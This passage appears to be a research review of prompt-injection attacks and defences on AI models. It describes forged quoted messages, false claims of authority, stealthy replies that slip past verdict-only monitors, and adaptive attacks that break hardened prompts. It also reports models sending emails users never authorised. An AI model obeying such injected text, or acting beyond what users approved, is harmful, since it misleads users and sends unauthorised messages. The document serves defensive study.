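Even a perfect boundary between trusted and untrusted sources would leave the assistant to decide what to believe. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their gates enforce such a boundary but do not determine which sources deserve trust. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) base their argument in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* on the same problem. They give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. Nothing in the email tells the assistant to disregard its instructions, and whether it should pay depends on whether the approval is real.

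Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the norms of the setting as well as on the information. A patient's diagnosis may properly pass to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Five parameters describe each norm, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply them to an assistant's actions as well as to its disclosures. The refund request could be described as follows.

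| Parameter | What it identifies | In the refund request |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | who made the request | the employee named in the email |
| Receiver | who receives the result | the employee, who gets the money |
| Subject | whose data or interests are at stake | the department whose budget pays |
| Information type | what the request is for | a travel refund |
| Transmission principle | what authorises it | the department head's approval |

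An attacker can give any of these a false value that would make the request proper if it were true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian interpret familiar injections this way. Text that imitates a system message falsifies the sender, and a command to disregard earlier instructions is a false claim of authority. An attacker can also try to influence the assistant's judgement of what is legitimate without falsifying any of the five, for instance by writing that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave.

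If the assistant sees the same email whether or not the department head approved the refund, it has to treat the two cases alike. If it accepts such claims of approval, it pays attackers, and if it rejects them, it turns away employees with real approval. Accepting some of the claims at random only divides the errors between the two groups. Reading the email more carefully does not help, because nothing in it shows whether the department head approved the refund.

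The argument is sound when the two cases look identical, but it doesn't establish how often that happens. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian present it as informal, and they state in the accompanying proof that a pair of identical-looking cases need not exist in every deployment. They expect the ambiguity to become more common as assistants act with less supervision, a forecast that their experiments have to support.

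### Testing the argument with emails

For the main experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair differing in a single clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a revised supplier agreement. One version claims that company policy has already authorised the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other says that an automated reply would be fine. The researchers combined each email with two user requests, one asking only for a summary and the other asking the assistant to reply. Sending an email is appropriate only when the user asks for a reply, whichever clause the email contains.

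They first tested whether two of Meta's injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could pick out the versions of the emails that claim authority. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen email that claims authority as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. A good score was unlikely because the instructions for generating the emails kept the vocabulary of the two versions alike, and the detectors were not given the user's request. The result shows that detectors trained on the usual vocabulary of injection don't reliably detect false claims of authority, but not that a detector with access to the user's request would also fail.

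Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then tested whether assistants would send an email when the user had asked only for a summary. Llama 3.3 70B sent one in 54.0% of cases with the false claim of authority and 49.8% without it. The claim added only about four points, so most of the failures came from the model's general failure to stay within what the user had authorised. A version of the model trained to resist injection did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%. They suggest that its training had assumed a simpler kind of threat. Shilov and colleagues may have found part of the reason. In another email test, the same trained model tried to use tools in about 30% of runs in which the user wanted only a summary, apparently because it took the system prompt's instructions about tools as encouragement to use them. If so, the worse result may reflect a quirk of one model more than a general drawback of such training.

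The claims succeeded far more often once an attacker could refine them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to an assistant running on the same model, trying to make it send a message the user had not authorised. The attacking model knew the assistant's system prompt, and after each attempt a third model, acting as judge, reported how the assistant had interpreted the claim. With three independent series of up to 15 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Repeated attempts explain only part of this, because the attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

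The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email thread. In one case, the assistant had identified the original email as an injection, but when the same authorisation appeared in a forged quotation, it said the user had "explicitly stated" the permission. Emails that relied only on persuasion rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2, but the attacking model often broke its own rules and invented an agreement, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't treat that figure as a firm measurement.

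Two further experiments involved no attacker. In the first, a user gave an assistant a limited task in general terms, and a colleague then asked for something beyond it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 29.9% of cases with no earlier exchanges, and in 7.0% after a series of legitimate requests. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. In the second, one email combined a permitted request with a request to write to an outsider, which the user had not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the unapproved message only 6% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so 34% of the time and GPT-5.2 65%. Adding one sentence stating that messages to outsiders needed the user's approval cut GPT-5.2's figure to 12% and the other two to zero. Some of the confusion about context therefore comes from missing information, which a better prompt can supply.

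### What carries over to replies

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether an assistant acts, usually by sending an email, but one by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also examined the reply. They took about 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest, placed them in harmless emails, and asked for a summary with a warning about anything suspicious. Neither Llama nor its injection-trained version sent an email in response, so both would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only actions. But Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and the trained version only 54.6%, so users of the trained version would often have read an ordinary summary with no sign that someone had tampered with the email.

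Shilov and colleagues found the same side effect in a similar test of GPT-OSS-20B. The model flagged 11.03% of injections without their gates and 3.11% with them. Most attention heads had learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority had learned to attend to it more. With only that minority's gates switched on, the model flagged 28.20% of injections and still followed an injection in fewer than 1% of cases. So a model can resist injected commands without becoming worse at reporting them, even if the current training recipe tends to make it worse.

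The dilemma changes when the output is a reply, because a reply can repeat a claim and name its source, whereas an action such as sending an email either happens or doesn't. In the solver example, the assistant could answer that the formula is unsatisfiable according to the solver, and that a note in the folder claims the result came from an out-of-date version. That answer would serve the user whether or not the note is true. If the assistant instead ignored all such notes, it would hide real corrections from the user, and if it believed them all, whoever wrote the note would control its conclusion.

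Attribution is an advantage of replies, but it depends on the assistant keeping track of who claimed what. The forged quotations succeeded by making it lose track, and the assistant that treated a stranger's words as the user's own would presumably make the same mistake in a summary. Attribution also helps less when the user wants a single verdict. If someone asks whether a design is safe to build, a reply that lists two opposing claims doesn't answer the question.

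### When someone can check the claim

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that outside verification can resolve the dilemma. An assistant that can look up the department head's decision in the company's approval system can tell the two otherwise identical cases apart. They also mention cryptographic proof of a sender's identity, checks against external records, and asking the user. These measures would considerably weaken the paper's strongest attack, since a mail program could search the user's sent messages for the quotation. The 96.7% success rate therefore applies to an assistant that had no means of checking and whose system prompt told it not to ask the user before sending.

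They respond that an attacker can invent an unlimited variety of contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. Proof of identity confirms who wrote an email but not whether its contents are true, and no record will show whether a client is really about to leave. This is a good reason to doubt that verification can cover every context, but a developer with a narrow product may not need it to. An assistant that reports bank balances can check every figure it gives against the ledger. In the solver example, a program can run the solver again on the current formula to determine whether the note is right.

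A chat assistant can also check with the user, unlike an agent working unattended. The user can often confirm an authorisation, because it is supposed to have come from them. They are much less likely to know whether a claim on a web page is true, and may have asked the assistant for that reason. A small hotel's website may be the only source for its cancellation terms, and the assistant can then only report what is written there.

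## The case for fixing the answer outside the model

When a trusted source already holds the answer, as a bank's ledger holds an account balance, ordinary program code can look it up and print it, so the developer doesn't have to rely on a model to repeat it faithfully. People who favour this approach assume that an attacker may control every word the model writes, and they build the assistant so that the answer doesn't depend on those words. This protects the answer much better than a hardened prompt can, but only for questions that code can answer.

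### What a bounded reply requires

A bounded reply can take only forms that the developer fixed in advance, whatever the untrusted content contains. A bank's assistant might have eight of them, such as "Your balance is ..." and "Your last payment was ...". To stop an attacker from filling in the blanks, code must compute each value from trusted data and write it into the reply without passing it through the model. Untrusted content can then, at most, affect which of the eight forms the customer sees. The display must also not add any links or images of its own.

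The model is still useful here because customers ask for their balance in countless ways, and it can match each request to the right form. If it reads only the customer's message when choosing the form, a stranger's document can't affect the choice unless the customer has pasted it into that message.

A ledger can mix trusted and untrusted data. The bank supplies the amounts, but the person who sends a payment usually types its reference, so a form that prints the reference puts a stranger's words into the reply. This is one reason for the rule about links and images. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, points out that a link can carry private data in its address, and that an image can leak data without a click because the user's software contacts the image's server to display it. Many chat programs turn anything that looks like a web address into a link.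 If the bank's program did this to payment references, a sender could place a working link inside a reply that the bank had otherwise written.

In the solver example, the answer comes from an enforcer, ordinary code that replaces the model's stated conclusion with a value computed from trusted data. Here it prints "unsatisfiable". The note about an out-of-date formula may still convince the model, but it doesn't affect the printed answer.

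### Which check catches every flipped answer

A developer might prefer to keep the model's reply and check it. Huang and Deng work out which checks are good enough. They write v for the solver's verified verdict and ρ(v) for the answer that follows from it. In their experiments, ρ turns the solver's result into a conclusion about the property. In the running example, the user asks about satisfiability itself, so ρ only restates the verdict. For a reply a, v̂(a) is the verdict restated in the reply and ê(a) is the reply's conclusion.

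A monitor is a program that compares some of these values and either passes or flags the reply. The table shows three possible monitors applied to the running example, where v is "unsatisfiable".

| Reply | Conclusion monitor: is ê(a) = ρ(v)? | Verdict monitor: is v̂(a) = v? | Consistency monitor: is ê(a) = ρ(v̂(a))? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | pass | pass | pass |
| Openly wrong | flag | flag | pass |
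| Stealthy | flag | pass | flag |

Only the conclusion monitor flags both wrong replies, because the other two lack the information to flag both. A stealthy reply restates the verdict correctly, so the verdict monitor receives the pair (unsatisfiable, unsatisfiable) and cannot distinguish it from a faithful reply. An openly wrong reply gives the consistency monitor the pair (satisfiable, satisfiable), as would a faithful reply about a formula that really is satisfiable. The verdict monitor is easy to build by mistake, since checking that a reply quotes the tool's output correctly seems sensible. It would have missed more than half of the successful attacks in Huang and Deng's experiments.

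Running the verdict and consistency monitors together catches every flip, because if the restated verdict matches the solver's and the conclusion follows from it, the conclusion is right. But they also flag a reply that misquotes the verdict and still reaches the right conclusion. The conclusion monitor would pass that reply.

To check a reply, the conclusion monitor has to compute the right answer, ρ(v), and a program that has the right answer can print it. Conversely, an enforcer can serve as a monitor by comparing its own answer with the model's conclusion. Huang and Deng therefore prove that a monitor with no misses and no false alarms exists exactly when a sound enforcer does, and that both exist exactly when code can compute the answer from the verdict. A developer would usually prefer the enforcer, because a monitor that blocks a hijacked reply leaves the user with no answer, so an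 attacker who can't change the answer can still suppress it.

Huang and Deng tried this arrangement on four open models, using pressure from the user instead of an injection. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got the opposite result. Llama 3.1 then contradicted the verified verdict in 62% of runs, Qwen 2.5 in 23%, Gemma 3 in 17% and gpt-oss-20B in none. The program delivered the verified verdict itself and only logged what the model wrote, so the delivered answer was right every time by design. The experiment mainly shows how often the models' answers needed correcting.

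### What the theorems leave open

An enforcer correctly answers the formula it is given, but that formula may not express the question the user meant. Huang and Deng assume that the model has translated the question correctly, and they cite a 2022 study in which a strong model produced perfect translations for only 38 of 150 statements. Models have improved since then, but the assumption remains. A fixed form can reduce the risk by repeating the question it answers, so that the user may notice a wrong formula or account.

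A monitor also has to find the conclusion in the reply. This was easy in the experiments because each reply ended with two fixed lines. An ordinary reply might say that a design appears sound, subject to the concerns in a reviewer's note, and no simple program could reliably decide whether that counts as a pass. A second model could decide, but it is open to injection too, because the attacker may have shaped the text it reads. An enforcer that replaces only the conclusion has the same problem, but one that discards the whole reply does not.

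Users may also want an explanation, but the theorem covers only one field of the reply, the conclusion. Suppose the program prints "unsatisfiable" as the last line but keeps the three paragraphs above it, in which the model argues that the solver read an old file and that the formula can be satisfied after all. The conclusion is correct by Huang and Deng's definition, yet a reader could easily believe the paragraphs.

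The developer could drop the explanation, or have a model write it from trusted material alone. In the solver example, the program would leave the note out of the input, strip the comments from the formula, and ask the model to explain the verdict. The model might still explain it badly, but not because of anything the attacker wrote. The second option works only if the explanation needs nothing from the untrusted files.

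The equivalence between monitors and enforcers also doesn't hold for every kind of question. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question amounts to knowing it, but some other questions have answers that are easy to check and hard to find. For example, a program can quickly check whether two numbers multiply to give a certain 600-digit number, but finding two such numbers may be beyond any computer. An assistant could let a model suggest answers to such questions and show only those that pass the check, even though nobody could build a practical enforcer.

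Huang and Deng also argue that no defence on the output can hold the flip rate below one for questions whose answers code can't compute from the verdict. This assumes an attacker who can set the model's conclusion at will, which their own attackers could not do. Taken literally, the claim is too strong even against such an attacker. A program that ignored the model and tossed a coin would be wrong only half the time on a yes-or-no question, and a program that always declined to answer would never report a flipped conclusion. Neither program would be useful, but the argument does support a narrower claim that a program with no independent access to the truth can't guarantee an answer that is both informative and correct.

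### Counting the attacker's options

Information theory offers a rough measure of how much a bounded reply takes away from an attacker. A choice between two options is one bit, and a choice among N options is log₂ N bits. An attacker who can pick any of eight forms therefore controls at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A free-text reply of 200 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, gives a maximum of

200 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 200 × 16.6 ≈ 3,300 bits.

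Most of those token sequences are gibberish, and an attacker rarely fully controls the wording, so the real figure is lower. Even a tenth of it would leave room for a false warning and a web address.

Restricting a value's type doesn't always limit how much information it can carry. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let a model that reads untrusted text pass on only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, because none of these can express an instruction. But a single 64-bit whole number can hold eight characters of ordinary text, and fifty such numbers carry 3,200 bits, nearly as many as the free-text reply. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists for this reason. Narrowing the range of a value also helps. In their shopping assistant, the model turns each customer review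 into scores, including a whole number from 0 to 10 for how strongly the review supports the product. That score carries about 3.5 bits.

An injection in a fake review can push this score to 10, but a fake review that simply praised the product could do the same. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about an assistant that searches files for invoices. A malicious file can trick the model into labelling it an invoice, but its author could have got the same label by submitting a real invoice. In both cases, the restriction means that an injection can do no more than ordinary false data could.

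The number of bits an attacker controls shows how many options they have, but not how much harm each option can do. One bit can change "the design failed" to "the design passed", and someone might build a bridge because of that answer. It therefore matters whether every option is true. If each of the bank's eight forms prints a value from the ledger, an attacker who controls the choice of form can only show the customer a true statement that the customer didn't ask for. But if a model reads an untrusted report and then chooses between "safe" and "unsafe", an attacker who controls that choice can make it give the false answer. An enforcer takes even this one-bit choice away from the attacker, because code chooses the form from the trusted verdict.

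### Separating the planner from the text

Most published designs that move decisions out of the model aim to protect the assistant's actions. They are still relevant to its replies because they show how a program can use untrusted text without letting that text control everything else.

Willison proposed an assistant built from two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model processes that content and has no tools. If a user requests a summary of the latest email, the privileged model issues a command to fetch it, and the controller stores the email as $VAR1. The privileged model then issues a command to summarise $VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and signals to the privileged model only that the summary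 is ready. Finally, the privileged model issues a command to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

An injection in the email can't reach the model that controls the tools, because that model only handles the names. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to sort a text into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the output is exactly one of them and pass it on. A reply limited to a fixed set of answers needs the same kind of restricted channel.

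The summary itself has no such bound. The quarantined model writes it after reading the attacker's email, and the controller shows it to the user unchanged. Jacob and colleagues describe a summary handled this way as "safely read by the user". This protects the tools, since the user isn't a model that will act on a hidden command, but the user is no safer than with a summary from an unprotected assistant, because the attacker may have determined every word. Willison recognised part of this danger when he warned that injected text could persuade users to copy scrambled private data into a website themselves. He called his own proposal "pretty bad", mainly because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

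In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another gap and proposed a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025) describes their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes. An injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, so the document goes to the wrong person even though every step happens as planned.

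CaMeL has the privileged model write its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from, so an address that the quarantined model extracted from an email is treated as untrusted, like the email itself. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the values against a policy, which might allow messages to addresses the user already trusts and require approval for any others. The interpreter can also require the quarantined model's output to have the form of an email address, but the attacker's address has that form just as Bob's does, so stopping the attack depends on checking where the address came from.

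*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. FIDES labels every piece of data by how secret and how trustworthy it is. When the planner needs information from a hidden text, a quarantined model answers in a strict format. The software enforces this format through constrained decoding, which at each step lets the model pick only tokens that keep the output valid. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in the AgentDojo benchmark, but when the policies were switched off, injections succeeded against every planner tested, including FIDES. The protection therefore came from the checks before each action, and hiding the text was not enough.

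Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collect these ideas into six patterns. Their guiding rule is that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The right-hand column of the table applies the patterns to replies rather than actions.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still change in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from predefined actions and never reads their results | Which action runs, if the injection is in the user's message |
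| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Any text the model writes after reading that data |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value | The value for that one document |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text only by name | Any text the quarantined model writes |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Any text the quarantined models write |
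| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's message before a model words the result | Everything, if the injection is in the retrieved result |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate plan-then-execute with a user who wants to send the day's schedule to a manager. An injection in the calendar can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the message that the manager receives. That message has the same weakness as a reply, because a model writes it after reading untrusted text.

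These designs could produce a bounded reply when the answer comes from a trusted tool. For the solver question, a CaMeL-style planner could write a program that runs the solver and sends its verdict straight to a fixed form. The note would never enter the calculation, and no model would word the result. The designs permit this but don't require it, and for most requests the planner would use a quarantined model to write the text.

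### Why the guarantees stop before the reply

CaMeL expressly excludes attacks that affect only text, such as a poisoned document that leads to a misleading summary, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of such systems by researchers at a security company. Narisetty and colleagues regard a chatbot that says something harmful as a failure of content, and an agent that does something harmful as a failure of authorisation. These systems are meant to prevent the second kind of failure. The researchers add that the undefended text channel will grow as assistants write more text that people act on.

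The exclusion follows from how the policies work. A policy decides whether a value may reach a tool based on where the value came from. For example, it can block sending a document to an address that came from a stranger's email. But a summary of that email has to come from the email, so a policy that kept untrusted values out of replies would block all such summaries, and one that allowed them would also let a hijacked summary through. The record of a value's origin shows who could have influenced it, but not whether it is accurate.

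The program could still use that record to display the summary under a label naming the email it came from. Because code would write the label, the attacker couldn't remove it. The user would then know whose claims they might be reading, but not whether the summary matched the email.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes a different route but has the same limit. It tests each proposed tool call by running the agent again on a version of the outside text that has less power to command it. A call that the user's request justifies should reappear in the second run, while one that an injection caused should vanish or change. The paper explicitly excludes attacks that need no tool from its goals, such as manipulating an agent into writing a biased review of a paper. It's hard to see how the test would extend to written replies. A payment to the right person should stay the same when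 the document has less influence, but nearly everything in a good summary comes from the document, and the summary's wording will differ between runs anyway.

Jacob and colleagues draw the boundary differently. They exclude attacks that mislead the model with false information because, they argue, the model's task stays the same. The note in the solver example misleads the model in this way. An enforcer doesn't use the model's conclusion, so it protects the answer however we classify the note.

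### Secret strings and misleading sentences

Code can inspect free text reliably when it is given exactly what to look for. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that blocks any reply containing part of the system prompt, where they had hidden three passwords and codes. They attribute its success to three properties: it is unaffected by what the attacker persuaded the model to do, it always makes the same decision about the same reply, and it has only a short list of strings to find. A filter on incoming messages has no such list.

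Even this filter catches only exact copies. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss a secret that the model paraphrased, spelled out letter by letter or encoded in base64. There are unlimited ways to express a secret, so the filter cannot list them all. A developer can avoid much of the problem by keeping passwords out of the prompt, which Deep and colleagues also recommend.

A search for forbidden strings can't detect whether a reply is misleading, because that depends on the facts and on what the reply leaves out. The same words, "You can cancel at any time", are accurate for one contract and false for another. Even when they are true, they can mislead if the contract charges a large fee for cancelling and the reply doesn't mention it.

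Requiring certain strings instead of forbidding them doesn't help much. A program could require every reply in the solver example to contain the word "unsatisfiable". The stealthy reply contains it, and so would a sentence claiming that the "unsatisfiable" result is out of date. The program can check that a word is present, but checking what the reply asserts would require interpreting the sentence. A model could attempt that, but the attacker could target it too. An enforcer therefore writes the answer itself instead of searching for it in the model's prose.

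### Summaries of untrusted documents

Fixing the answer outside the model doesn't work for summaries of untrusted documents. An enforcer needs a trusted value to report, but the only source for a summary is the document itself. Ordinary code can't work out what the document means, and a model has to read the attacker's text to do so.

Code can sometimes supply part of the answer. If a user wants a summary of an invoice, and the company's purchasing system holds the agreed price, the program can print that price beside the summary. Without such a record, the program might check that the total in the summary appears somewhere in the invoice. This would catch a figure the model invented, but not one the attacker typed into the document.

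The developer can also limit how far an injection spreads. Suppose a user has five unread emails, one of them from an attacker. The program could follow the map-reduce pattern and have a separate model summarise each email without access to the others, then print each summary under the sender's address as recorded by the mail system. The attacker could then corrupt only the summary of the malicious email. Even a faithful summary of that email would have passed on the attacker's claims, though probably less persuasively.

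Another option is to let the model select text but not write any. The model could return the numbers of the three most important lines in a 60-line email, and the program would copy out those lines. There are 34,220 ways to choose three lines from 60, so an attacker could control about 15 bits of the reply. The reply could contain only text from the email. But an attacker who controlled just one comment in a long thread could still use an injection there to keep a colleague's warning out of the chosen lines. Readers would also get extracts, when many of them wanted an explanation.

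Some requests need more than separate summaries or extracts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an email assistant for a paragraph on the current status of Project A. The emails may disagree, and writing a useful paragraph means weighing them against each other. One model therefore has to read all the emails, including the attacker's, and write the paragraph. Unless the company keeps a trusted record of the project, the program has nothing to compare that paragraph with.

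## Whether hardened prompts hold against attackers who adapt

When code can't supply the answer, as with the paragraph on Project A, the developer has to rely on the model and its prompt. A hardened prompt stops most fixed injections, but it fails much more often when the attacker tailors the injection to that prompt or keeps revising it until it works. The newest commercial models resist injection far better than those of 2025, although attackers still succeed against some of them within a few attempts.

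### Flipping a verified answer

Huang and Deng's solver experiment comes closest to measuring hijacked replies. They tested five open models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, on 24 formulas each, half of them satisfiable. They put the injection either in a comment inside the formula or in a note beside the result, and wrote a blatant and a subtle template for each position. They ran each template 120 times with an ordinary system prompt and 120 times with the hardened one. They also wrote two notes to counter the hardened prompt. The table gives the share of replies with a flipped conclusion.

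| Injection | Ordinary prompt | Hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant, inside the formula | 70% | 7% |
| Subtle, inside the formula | 47% | 14% |
| Blatant, in a note | 57% | 17% |
| Subtle, in a note | 71% | 18% |
| All four fixed templates | 61% | 14% |
| Adaptive note dismissing the warning about untrusted input | 64% | 43% |
| Adaptive note claiming higher authority | 75% | 22% |

With no injection, the models almost always reported the right conclusion. Llama made the only errors, 4 in 240.

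Against the ordinary prompt, the note that dismisses the warning did about as well as the fixed notes. Against the hardened prompt it did more than twice as well as any of them, so its advantage came from knowing the defence. The note claiming higher authority did little better than the subtle fixed note. It succeeded in 22% of trials, compared with 18%, and with 120 trials each the difference could easily be chance. Huang and Deng wrote both adaptive notes by hand and didn't refine them against the models' replies, so a more persistent attacker would probably exceed 43%.

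The averages don't show how much the models differed. Hardening cut flips from 91% to 26% for gpt-oss-20B, from 81% to 14% for Gemma, from 54% to 24% for Llama, from 53% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1, and from 28% to 1% for Qwen. The most easily flipped model, gpt-oss-20B, was also the only one that never switched to the opposite result when a user insisted on it, so resistance to a pushy user doesn't predict resistance to a planted note. Results for a single model also depended heavily on the template. With the ordinary prompt, the blatant note never worked on Qwen, but the subtle one worked 58% of the time, so a developer who tried only the blatant note would have concluded that Qwen needed no protection.

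After hardening, 68 of the 480 fixed attacks still flipped the conclusion. Of these 68, 53% were stealthy, so a monitor that checks only the restated result would pass them. A developer who combined the hardened prompt with this monitor would still let through about 7% of the fixed attacks.

In Huang and Deng's counts, hardening cut the stealthy replies from about 168 to 36 and the openly wrong ones from about 127 to 32, a drop of roughly three-quarters in each. This doesn't support their claim that hardening mostly removes the openly wrong replies and barely affects the stealthy ones. The mix of failures stayed almost the same, so the monitor is no more useful after hardening than before.

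These percentages can't be applied to a commercial product. Huang and Deng tested five models small enough to run on a desktop computer and left out frontier models, the most capable ones available. Those models might resist better, but real attackers might also write more effective injections than the synthetic templates used in the experiment. Each question had only two possible answers, so the experiment didn't measure how often injections partly distort a reply.

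### Attacks improved by search and by people

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Each automated attack repeats a loop in which a program proposes candidate injections, scores how well each one works, and uses the best to propose the next batch. In one version, a language model suggests changes to the best candidates. In another, the program also retrains the attacking model on the scores.

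The twelve defences included spotlighting and sandwiching. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but the search-based attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each.

One successful attack on sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. This attack doesn't depend on the model forgetting the user's task, so repeating the task does little to stop it. The reminder might even give the model more reason to complete the supposed first step. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without these defences. This suggests that the prompts blocked particular wordings but left the underlying weakness in place.

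A public competition with more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. These are counts, not rates, so they don't show that sandwiching is safer. Participants eventually succeeded in every scenario, while fixed attacks succeeded in none.

Trained defences did little better. Narisetty and colleagues, summarising this work, report that attacks succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and more than 90% of the time against two commercial injection detectors. They also cite a separate study in which gradient-based attacks succeeded almost every time against StruQ on one benchmark, and 88% of the time against SecAlign. These attacks need access to the model's weights, however.

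AgentDojo counts an attack as successful when the assistant takes a wrong action, so the 95% figures aren't rates of hijacked replies. They are still relevant because the same defences are used to protect replies. If a marker or reminder can't stop the model from adopting an attacker's task, there is little reason to expect it to stop the model from adopting an attacker's conclusion, though the success rate could differ.

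### How long nine configurations lasted

In April 2026, Deep and colleagues measured how long different defences hold up against a persistent attacker. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells testing for AI systems. They used direct injection, with an attacker posing as the user and trying to extract three secrets from the system prompt. This tests whether a model keeps following its standing instructions under pressure, but not whether it reports a document accurately.

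Both the attacker and the defended assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The attacker sent ten messages per round. After each round, it rewrote the most successful messages, analysed how the assistant had refused the others, and tried new strategies from a library of more than 40. A program scored each reply from 0 to 1, adding 0.30 for every secret it contained and smaller amounts for the assistant's persona name and copied phrases.

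Most of the defences looked fairly good after 25 rounds. Deep and colleagues then continued until a reply scored at least 0.9 or the campaign reached 500 rounds.

| Defence | Round of the first reply scoring 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| Filter on incoming messages | 39 |
| Written security rules | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's message | 84 |
| System prompt declared to have top priority | 247 |
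| Security rules at the start and end | 277 |
| Filter on outgoing replies | none in 500 |
| All of these together | none in 500 |

Scores stayed near zero for most of each campaign, then jumped to 0.9 or higher in a single round when the defence failed. The defence with rules at both ends had leaked only a fragment after 25 rounds, so a developer who stopped testing there would have badly overrated it. The exact order in the table may not mean much, since each round number seems to come from a single campaign.

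Deep and colleagues report that the outgoing filter let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 that they describe would make 30,000. A bigger problem is that the filter and the scoring program both search for exact copies of text from the system prompt. The filter therefore blocks almost anything the scoring program could have counted as a leak, so a result of zero is nearly guaranteed. The test confirms that ordinary code reliably blocks exact copies, but it could not have detected a leak in any other form.

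Another result favours prompt-based defences. Deep and colleagues removed the outgoing filter from the combined configuration and ran another 5,000 attacks. These produced 23 leaks, but none scored above 0.10, and a single secret is worth 0.30, so no secret leaked in full. Each remaining defence had failed within 2,800 attacks when used alone, yet together they withstood 5,000. This doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. However, one of the layers was a filter on incoming messages, so the result can't be credited to the prompts alone, and a longer campaign might still have succeeded.

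They also attacked three models with no added defence beyond their default safety settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal them all in one reply. Each model played both attacker and defender, so Claude's better result may partly reflect a weaker or more reluctant attacker.

### How much adaptation adds

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on the same seven defences, including spotlighting, sandwiching, two detectors and Meta-SecAlign. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 points.

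The two averages come from different sets of cases. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40 of the 420 cases they used for the fixed attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), an account of related work from the same universities, the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model. Fixed attacks would probably also have succeeded more often on those 40 cases, so adaptation may account for only part of the 20-point difference. But for some defences, the attack success rate was low with fixed attacks and reached 50% with adaptive ones, a larger increase than the average.

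The related work also tested whether training on more attacks makes a model safer. The researchers ran two published attack tools against Qwen3-4B and retrained a copy of the model on the attacks each tool found. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but the model trained on the larger set did worse against new attacks. At worst, attackers hijacked it in 19 of the 40 cases, compared with 11 for the other model. The difference is small in absolute terms, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four comparisons.

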